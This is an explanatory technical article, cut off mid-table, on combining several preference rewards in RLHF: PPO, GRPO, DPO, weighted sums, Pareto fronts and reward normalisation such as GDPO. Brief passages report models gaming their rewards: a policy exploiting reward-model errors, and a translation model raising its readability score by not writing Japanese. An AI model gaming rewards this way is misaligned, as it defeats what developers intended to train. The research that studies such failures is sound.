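# Combining several preference rewards in RLHF: weighted sums, contrastive methods and other alternatives

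## How human preferences become a reward, and why there are several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then continues with text about senators, gambling legislation and plant breeders' rights. RLHF is part of the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

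People want an assistant's answers to be helpful, harmless, correct and reasonably short, and an answer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Developers can treat each property as a separate objective, with its own reward or its own comparison data. They then have to combine the objectives at some stage, because they are training one model.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic pipeline in three phases. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Then the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to give more answers of the kind people marked as better. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind much of the early recipe, used about 33,000 prompts in the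 second phase and 31,000 in the third.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each answer, and the second phase yields only choices between pairs. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

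Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The spread of the scores reflects how predictably people chose between the answers, rather than how much the property matters, which complicates adding the scores of two reward models.

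The third phase maximises the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of the first phase. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π favours answers that π_ref would rarely give. A large β keeps π close to π_ref.

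The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained language models against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting its errors. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

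### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Classic RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes an answer more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage. To estimate the expected score, PPO trains a second network, the value function, which is typically another copy of the language model and makes a prediction at every token. PPO also takes several update steps on each batch of answers. To limit how far these steps change the model, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set margin in the desired direction.

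*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of answer i, whose reward is r_i, is (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. GRPO saves a lot of memory and suits tasks such as mathematics, where sampling many attempts is natural.

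Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the model that maximises the penalised objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimise directly:

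L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most weight in the update. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers can fall, as long as the rejected one's falls faster. DPO needs much less compute than PPO and is simpler to run. But basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may differ greatly from what the model would write by that point in training. Lambert thinks this is one likely reason reinforcement learning tends to reach higher peak performance. He also thinks the choice among DPO-style algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

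### Why one score is not enough

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. If the two properties had been unrelated, the results would have been near chance, so the two objectives conflicted on these data.

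*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer. One is more complete and better organised, which makes it both more helpful and more harmful. An annotator who has to say which answer is "better" must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the label doesn't record how they did so. *Safe RLHF* therefore has annotators judge the two properties separately.

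Bai and colleagues were fairly optimistic that one reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their mixed reward models learned to favour help in ordinary cases and refusal in harmful ones, and larger models (up to 52 billion parameters) did this better and were less sensitive to the mix of data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found more problems. They trained 54 reward models from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On a test of requests that a model should answer rather than refuse, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly in 6% of cases. Of the items that at least one model trained on a single kind of data got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

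That comparison is harsh because it sets the mixed model against whichever specialist was right. On the easy questions of AlpacaEval, a standard helpfulness test, the mixed models matched the helpfulness specialists, at 88% against 87%. The heavy losses came on adversarial tests, where the wrong answer looks helpful on the surface and the harmlessness specialists had done better. Model size probably explains some of the disagreement with Bai and colleagues.

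Models that reason at length before answering are slow and expensive, so developers often add a length penalty to the reward for accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the common form, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one gets 0. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.8 and one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.5. The paper reports that combining the two rewards this naively often lowers performance.

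Yet shorter outputs are not always less accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length on three models and found that the accuracy of individual answers did not rise steadily with output length. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer more likely to be right, but it also made individual answers vary more around it. A length penalty can therefore improve both brevity and accuracy at some lengths, but improve one at the expense of the other at different lengths. The best penalty strength varied across models and methods.

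Training can also improve easier objectives at the expense of harder ones. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity together. With a plain weighted sum, conciseness and clarity improved, but accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 ended at 36%, about 15 points below its peak earlier in training.

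### The Pareto front

Suppose that four versions of a model have these scores out of ten:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 |

B beats D on both objectives, so there is no reason to use D. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

The front helps distinguish disagreements about values from training problems, which are easy to confuse. Someone who finds version A too risky wants a different point on the front, whereas better training could improve version D on both objectives. Researchers who compare methods therefore often train a series of models with different priorities and plot the results. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for helpfulness and harmlessness, looking for a method whose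 curve lies outside the others.

### Where the objectives can be combined

Preferences can be combined as early as the labels. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a baseline called DPO-safe-first, which labels the more helpful answer as preferred if both are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise. Ordinary DPO can then be run on these labels. The rule is easy to understand, but changing the priorities means relabelling the data and training again.

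The usual method is to train a reward model for each objective, then train the language model to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ..., with weights fixed in advance. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) does a separate training run for every weight vector (list of weights) that someone wants to serve.

Objectives can also be combined one step later, by adding advantages instead of rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compute an advantage for each objective inside PPO and take a weighted sum. If nothing else happens in between, this is equivalent to adding the rewards with the same weights, because subtracting an expected score and taking a weighted sum can be done in either order. The results differ when each advantage is rescaled before the addition, as in GDPO, a method Lu and Jiang describe.

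A method can also work with each objective's gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to improve that objective. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) does this. The method can then look for a direction that improves several objectives at once, but this requires a separate backward pass through the network for each one.

DPO has no explicit rewards to add, so the objectives are combined in the loss. The simplest version, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline, computes a DPO loss on each set of comparisons and takes a weighted average. Their own method includes the scores from the other objectives' reward models in the loss.

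Finally, developers can train one model per objective and combine the models by averaging their parameters or mixing their next-token probabilities. Mixing probabilities requires running every model at every token. Both approaches let developers adjust the balance after training, but Lee and colleagues object that nobody has optimised the intermediate blends. They propose a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful").

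Developers of large models now also commonly train specialists first and combine them afterwards, though mostly for skills rather than preferences. Lambert reports that several recent models, including Kimi K3 (nine specialists) and DeepSeek V4 (more than ten), use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a final model generates its own answers and learns from the specialists' predictions on them.

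### "Contrastive" and "multi-preference"

The word "contrastive" has three meanings in this literature. A contrastive loss compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and DPO is the main example. A contrastive reward is used in PPO. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), the starting model answers each prompt several times, the reward model scores those baseline answers, and PPO trains on the reward minus the baseline. This stage doesn't use pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third meaning concerns prompts. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) uses an expert prompt and an adversarial prompt for each objective and contrasts the next-token probabilities they produce, which steers the output without changing any parameters.

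"Multi-preference" is also ambiguous. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO from one pair of answers per prompt to sets of accepted and rejected answers. A single reward model can be used to score the answers and split them at the average, so the method learns from many answers but does not necessarily have more than one objective.

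## The weighted sum of rewards in PPO

Classic RLHF needs few changes to handle several objectives, because PPO can use the weighted sum in place of the usual single reward. Lee and colleagues trace the idea to multi-objective reinforcement learning, where weighted sums were already a standard way to combine several rewards into one.

### One training step

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.1. A simplified training step runs like this:

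1. The language model writes a response to a prompt.
2. Each reward model scores the response. Say it gets 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness.
3. The training code multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.
4. It subtracts the KL penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). If the log-probability of the response is 2 higher than under the reference model, the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 0.3.
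5. It subtracts the score that the value function predicted. If that was 0.1, the advantage is 0.2.
6. The advantage is positive, so PPO makes the response more probable.

The response scored badly on harmlessness, yet training reinforces it. By the time PPO computes the update, the two scores have become one number.

Real implementations work token by token. The KL penalty applies to every token, while the weighted score usually arrives at the last one. PPO then computes the advantage of token t as

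A_t = Σ_k (γλ)^k δ_{t+k}, where δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

R_t is the weighted reward at that token minus the penalty, and V(s_t) is the value function's prediction of the reward still to come. The constants γ and λ, between 0 and 1, reduce the influence of later tokens.

PPO can also sum the objectives' advantages instead of their rewards, as Lee and colleagues do. The result is the same if the value predictions add up in the same way. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sums advantages because its method adjusts part of the weighting at every step, and separate advantages let it do this without a backward pass for each objective.

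In GRPO, it matters whether rewards are summed before or after they are normalised, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two unrelated rewards have equal weights, but one has a standard deviation of 3 within the group and the other 0.3. If they are summed first, the first reward accounts for 99% of the variance of the sum, and so for nearly all of the training signal. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes that a reward that varies a lot can dominate even when its weight is not the largest. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by standardising each reward separately and summing the resulting advantages. The result is still a weighted sum, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that conflicting objectives can interfere with each other just as they do when the rewards are added directly.

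### What the weighted sum optimises

It is possible to work out exactly which model would maximise the weighted sum minus the KL penalty, if training were perfect and the model could represent any distribution. Write R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + ... for the combined reward. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) [R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescaling:

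π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the total before rescaling, so the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R = β log(π_w/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π_w. In short:

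π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) / β)

This is the result behind DPO, with a weighted sum in place of a single reward.

The formula also relates the combined model to models trained on one objective each. Let π_i be the optimum for objective i alone, with the same reference model and the same β. Then exp(r_i/β) is proportional to π_i/π_ref, and substituting this for each reward gives

π_w ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σw_i) × π₁^(w₁) × π₂^(w₂) × ...

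If the weights sum to 1, the reference model cancels out of the formula for the optimal policy. The optimal policy is then the product of the single-objective optimal policies, each raised to the power of its weight, with the result rescaled so that probabilities sum to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) uses this rule to combine single-objective models during text generation, with no further training.

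In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested how well the formula describes actual training runs, which are finite and imperfect. Using small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, they trained one specialist per reward, combined the specialists with the product rule, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the weighted sum. Their method approximates the rule by applying it to each next token rather than to whole responses.

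With learned reward models and PPO, the combination achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from direct training. On mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and length, the combination came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single specialist differed from that model by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

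The formula was less reliable at predicting how far training moves the model. In the mathematics experiments and others with rule-based rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues scaled up the combined change to match the typical size of the specialists' changes. Part of the reason is that GRPO discards the overall scale of the reward, but the formula assumes a larger reward moves the model further.

### An example with three responses

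In a simple example, someone asks how to open a lock without the key, and the model has only three possible responses. Response A gives full instructions, B explains how locks work and suggests a locksmith, and C declines to help. The weights are equal and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Optimum | Optimum with helpfulness × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
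| A | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the weighted sum gives 0.82 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.54 for C. Dividing these by their total of 2.18 gives the optimal probabilities in the table. A is still the most likely response, despite having the lowest weighted sum, because its reference probability was the highest. With β at 0.1, its probability would fall below 1%.

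The product form gives the same probabilities. Training on helpfulness alone would give 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04 (approximately), and training on harmlessness alone would give 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response, taking the square root (because each weight is 0.5) and rescaling gives 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25.

Suppose the helpfulness reward model gave scores three times as large (6, 3 and 0). Its ranking of the responses and the weights of 0.5 each would stay the same, but A's probability would rise to 0.69 and C's would drop to 0.06. The average harmlessness score would fall from about 0.5 to −0.3, which is worse than the reference model's 0.2.

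The scale of a reward therefore acts as an extra weight. If both weights are 0.5, tripling the helpfulness scores has the same effect as changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and halving β. This gives helpfulness more influence and weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Reward models can differ in scale by accident, so equal weights do not ensure that the objectives count equally, and many developers normalise the rewards before adding them.

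### How one score makes up for another

Response B does reasonably well on both objectives, while C is perfectly safe but useless. They have the same weighted sum because C's high harmlessness score fully compensates for its lack of helpfulness. Training therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and B remains one and a half times as likely as C, as in the reference model.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves the corresponding result for GRPO. When the weighted rewards are added before normalisation, any two responses in a group with the same sum get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ.

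*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses, each compared with a reference answer on two properties. The first response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property. The second wins 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. Most people who care about both properties would choose the first, but a sum of rewards rates the two responses equally. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so relative to the reference answer the first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4 and the second gets 4.6 − 0.2 = 4.4.

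A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective compensate for a low score on another. Developers often want this, since a slightly longer answer may be worthwhile if it is much clearer. Compensation is harder to defend when one objective, such as safety, is a minimum requirement, because a sufficiently helpful answer to a dangerous request can outscore a refusal. Gates, constraints and transformed rewards can limit this compensation.

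### Fine-Grained RLHF

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early demonstration of weighted sums in RLHF. They trained T5-large, a fairly small language model, to answer factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information.

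Each kind of error had its own reward model. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model did the same for each full sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer once. The weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and PPO maximised the weighted sum minus a KL penalty on every token. The balance also depends on how often each reward is given, because an answer receives the relevance reward several times and the completeness reward only once. Running three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to the training time.

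Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF, which used one reward model trained on overall preferences. Annotators rated the fine-grained answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The gain is modest, and the weighted sum may not be its main cause. The fine-grained rewards showed where in the answer the errors were, which a single score at the end can't do. The overall reward model was also poor, agreeing with annotators on only 57% of pairs, against 71% for the completeness model.

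The experiments on changing the weights are more informative. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 110 |

Relevance and factuality are the shares of text in which their reward models detected no error, and completeness is the average score from its reward model. Changing one weight by 0.1 moved all three objectives. Wu and colleagues think this is because the relevance reward discourages background material. With a higher relevance weight, the model answers more directly and draws less on the passages, so it leaves out more information and makes more factual mistakes.

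They also tried removing one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the average output length on the development set rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied large chunks of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it gave short, direct answers and made up many facts. There was also a trade-off between relevance and completeness during normal training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then rose.

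### How developers choose the weights

Developers mostly choose weights by trial and error. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions in various languages from English documents, first gave each of three rewards a weight of 1. It then reduced the weight of the reward for using the right language to 0.5, so that reward would not dominate early training at the expense of using the evidence.

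*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over a baseline, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In small trials with a correctness bonus of 1.0, the model concentrated on writing correct kernels and explored faster ones too little, and its reward levelled off and eventually fell. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. Since only correct kernels earned the speedup reward, the bonus was there mainly to help the model learn. The best weights for training may therefore differ from those that reflect what the developers value.

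The effect of a weight also depends on the shape of the reward it multiplies. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) sums weighted rewards for correctness, length and format. Its length reward is highest at a target length and falls off on both sides, so raising its weight pushes answers towards the target. Raising the weight on a simple length penalty would instead keep pushing answers to be shorter.

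The weights don't have to sum to 1. In PPO with a KL penalty, doubling them all has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty coefficient β. In standard GRPO, a factor common to all the rewards cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

### One run per weight vector

Once training ends, the balance is built into the model's parameters, so MORLHF needs a new run for every change of weights.

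Zhou and colleagues needed 13.8 GPU hours to train each model that balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, and 34 for each model that wrote long answers to questions. They used six weightings for the first task, so one curve took about 83 GPU hours. Covering all the weightings in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues' single model, which takes the weights in its prompt, needed 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to train a model for each preference.

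Training with more weightings doesn't necessarily produce more varied results. In a toy task that He and colleagues used to test PPO, a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They trained with nine weightings, from 0.1 to 0.9, but one of the two rewards dominated the results. Depending on the shape of the Pareto front, changing the weights can make the outcome jump from one extreme to the other, with little in between.

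The cost is less of a problem for a company that releases one model to everybody, because it needs only one good set of weights. It can search for that set, perhaps with small trial runs like those in *Kevin*, and then do a single large run.

### Recipes in model reports from 2025 and 2026

Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), specifies the full reward for mathematics and programming problems. A response gets 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 if the answer is correct. It can lose up to 0.1 for approaching or exceeding the maximum length, and it gains 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. A response in the wrong format gets 0, and the system doesn't grade it further.

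With these numbers, the smaller rewards can do little to make up for a wrong answer. A wrong answer that does everything else right gets 0.2, while a correct one that is too long and mixes languages still gets 0.9. The smaller rewards matter mostly when the model's attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, because the attempts' scores then differ only in those rewards. Mistral was satisfied that the model followed the user's language with very little mixing and kept its performance on reasoning tasks.

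*Magistral* uses GRPO but removes the KL penalty, on the grounds that the model moves far from the reference model anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference model in memory takes too many resources. Without the penalty, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and a perfect optimiser would produce only the highest-scoring responses, however unlikely they were under the reference model.

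Other developers introduce the objectives in stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early reinforcement learning stage that trains the model to reason better and keep to one language. A later stage aims to make the model more helpful and harmless while continuing to improve its reasoning.

Kimi K2.5 can split a task among several copies of itself, called sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the model that coordinates them trains on

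r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main reward, r_perf, is for success at the task. Two extra rewards are for working faster by running sub-agents in parallel and for making sure that all the sub-agents finish. These encourage the model to try parallel work early on, but their weights shrink to zero during training, so the model ends up training on r_perf alone. By then, it can't raise its score by starting sub-agents that serve no purpose.

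The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes three rewards, for format, length and diversity, each of which is either 0 or 1. GRPO trains on the smallest of the three instead of their weighted sum. A response that meets only two of the requirements therefore gets 0, whereas an equally weighted sum would give it two thirds of the maximum.

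## Baselines and normalisation: putting rewards on a common scale

Because the scale of a reward acts as an extra weight, developers often adjust the rewards before adding them. They can subtract a baseline from each reward to centre it near zero, or divide each reward by its spread so that all the rewards vary by similar amounts. Subtracting a baseline can make training steadier without changing which trade-off between the objectives is optimal. Dividing by the spread changes the optimal trade-off, and in GRPO-style methods it does so differently for every prompt.

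### Contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues proposed contrastive rewards in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, as a way to make PPO less sensitive to errors in the reward model. With k baseline answers from the starting model for each prompt (up to five in the experiments), a new answer earns

r_contrast(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ_j r(x, y_j)

If the baseline answers average 3 and the new answer scores 4, the reward is 1.

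The main experiments used Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of ordinary PPO, and human annotators settled the cases where GPT-4's verdicts were tied or inconsistent. On prompts that test harmlessness, the contrastive version won 32% of comparisons and lost 15%. On a safety dataset from Peking University, it won 37% and lost 31%. An independent reward model scored it higher in 74% of comparisons on summaries, 54% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 52% on the Peking University data, which is no better than chance with 500 prompts. On summaries, increasing the number of baseline answers from one to five raised the margin of wins over losses from 3 points to 28.

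Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found that this slowed learning, so in their experiments they removed the division and multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that restored its average size. They don't make clear whether the PPO baseline also ran without the division.

### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the optimum unchanged

Let b(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. If training uses r(x, y) − b(x) instead of r(x, y), the penalised objective for that prompt becomes

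Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − b(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]
= Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] − b(x)

The second line follows because the probabilities sum to 1. Every possible model loses the same amount, b(x), so the best model stays the same. The average baseline score meets the condition because the baseline answers are fixed before PPO starts.

The same holds for several rewards. Subtracting a separate baseline b_i(x) from each one lowers the weighted sum by w₁b₁(x) + w₂b₂(x) + ..., which again depends only on the prompt. In the earlier example about opening a lock, the reference model's average scores are 1.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Subtracting them lowers the weighted sum of each response by 0.75, from 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 to −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and the optimal probabilities are still 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25. If the helpfulness scores were three times as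 large, they would dominate just as much after the subtraction as before.

Any gain from the subtraction must therefore come from the training process. PPO estimates each update from a limited sample of answers, and a good baseline makes those estimates less noisy. The value function is supposed to provide this baseline but is inaccurate early in training, whereas contrastive rewards supply one from the start. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the advantage as c(r − b), where b changes the variance of the update and only c changes its average. The factor that Shen and colleagues used to restore the size of the reward is part of c. Rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing the strength of the KL penalty, so some of their gain could come from that change.

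Shen and colleagues explain the gains differently. For rewards of 0 or 1, their formula for the average contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, where c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good answers. They conclude that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But ordinary rewards already do this, because a good answer scores 1 with probability 1 − c₁ and a bad one with probability c₀, so the average gap between them is 1 − c₀ − c₁ with or without a baseline.

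The formula also gives the wrong result in a simple case. When PPO starts, the new answers and the baseline answers come from the same model, so the average contrastive reward is zero. But the formula gives 0.19 if 80% of the answers are good and the reward model makes no errors.

A baseline does affect the optimum if a non-linear function, such as the log-sigmoid transform covered later, follows the subtraction.

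GRPO's group mean acts much like a prompt baseline. Including the scored answer in the group only shrinks every difference between reward and baseline by the same factor, (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers. Apart from this scaling, only the division by the standard deviation changes the average update.

### Two binary rewards in GRPO

Suppose a model answers each prompt twice and can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. The table shows the advantages of the two responses under GRPO, under GRPO without the division, and under GDPO, which normalises each reward separately.

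| Response 1 (correct, format) | Response 2 (correct, format) | Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. Dividing by n would give −1 and 1 instead of −0.71 and 0.71.

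In the first two rows, GRPO correctly favours the second response, but gives it no larger an advantage for meeting both requirements than for meeting one. *GDPO*, by researchers at NVIDIA, calls this a collapse of the reward signal. GRPO loses information about how much one prompt should count compared with another. It never changes the order of responses within a group, because it divides all their advantages by the same number.

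GDPO computes

A_j = Σ_i w_i (r_ij − mean_i) / std_i

where r_ij is reward i for response j, and the mean and standard deviation are those of reward i within the group. It then normalises the results over the whole batch. The advantages in each group already sum to zero, so this last step just divides everything by a common number, which stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

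Normalising each reward separately preserves fewer distinctions between responses than *GDPO* suggests. The paper gives the example of three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. According to the paper, GDPO should give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it also gives zero. Each response's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the two rewards have the same spread and their normalised values cancel exactly.

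*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the same per-reward normalisation four months earlier, without the batch step. The normalisation was meant to prevent one reward from dominating the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the GRPO advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising the rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

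Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised Llama 3.2 3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. Separate normalisation gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A GPT-4o-mini judge not used in training preferred the GRPO model to the untrained model in 36% of cases, compared with 69% for the separately normalised model. Separate normalisation also did better than GRPO with the other two base models. A smaller weight on readability might also have fixed the problem, but finding it would have required a search.

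### GDPO's results with equal weights

*GDPO* first tests tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its parameters. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
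| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The improvements over GRPO are modest, and smaller for the larger model. The more striking 0% is probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so format makes little difference to the total. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct or incorrect, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up their differences in format, which stay small without it.

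The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. At test time, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Training | MATH accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens |
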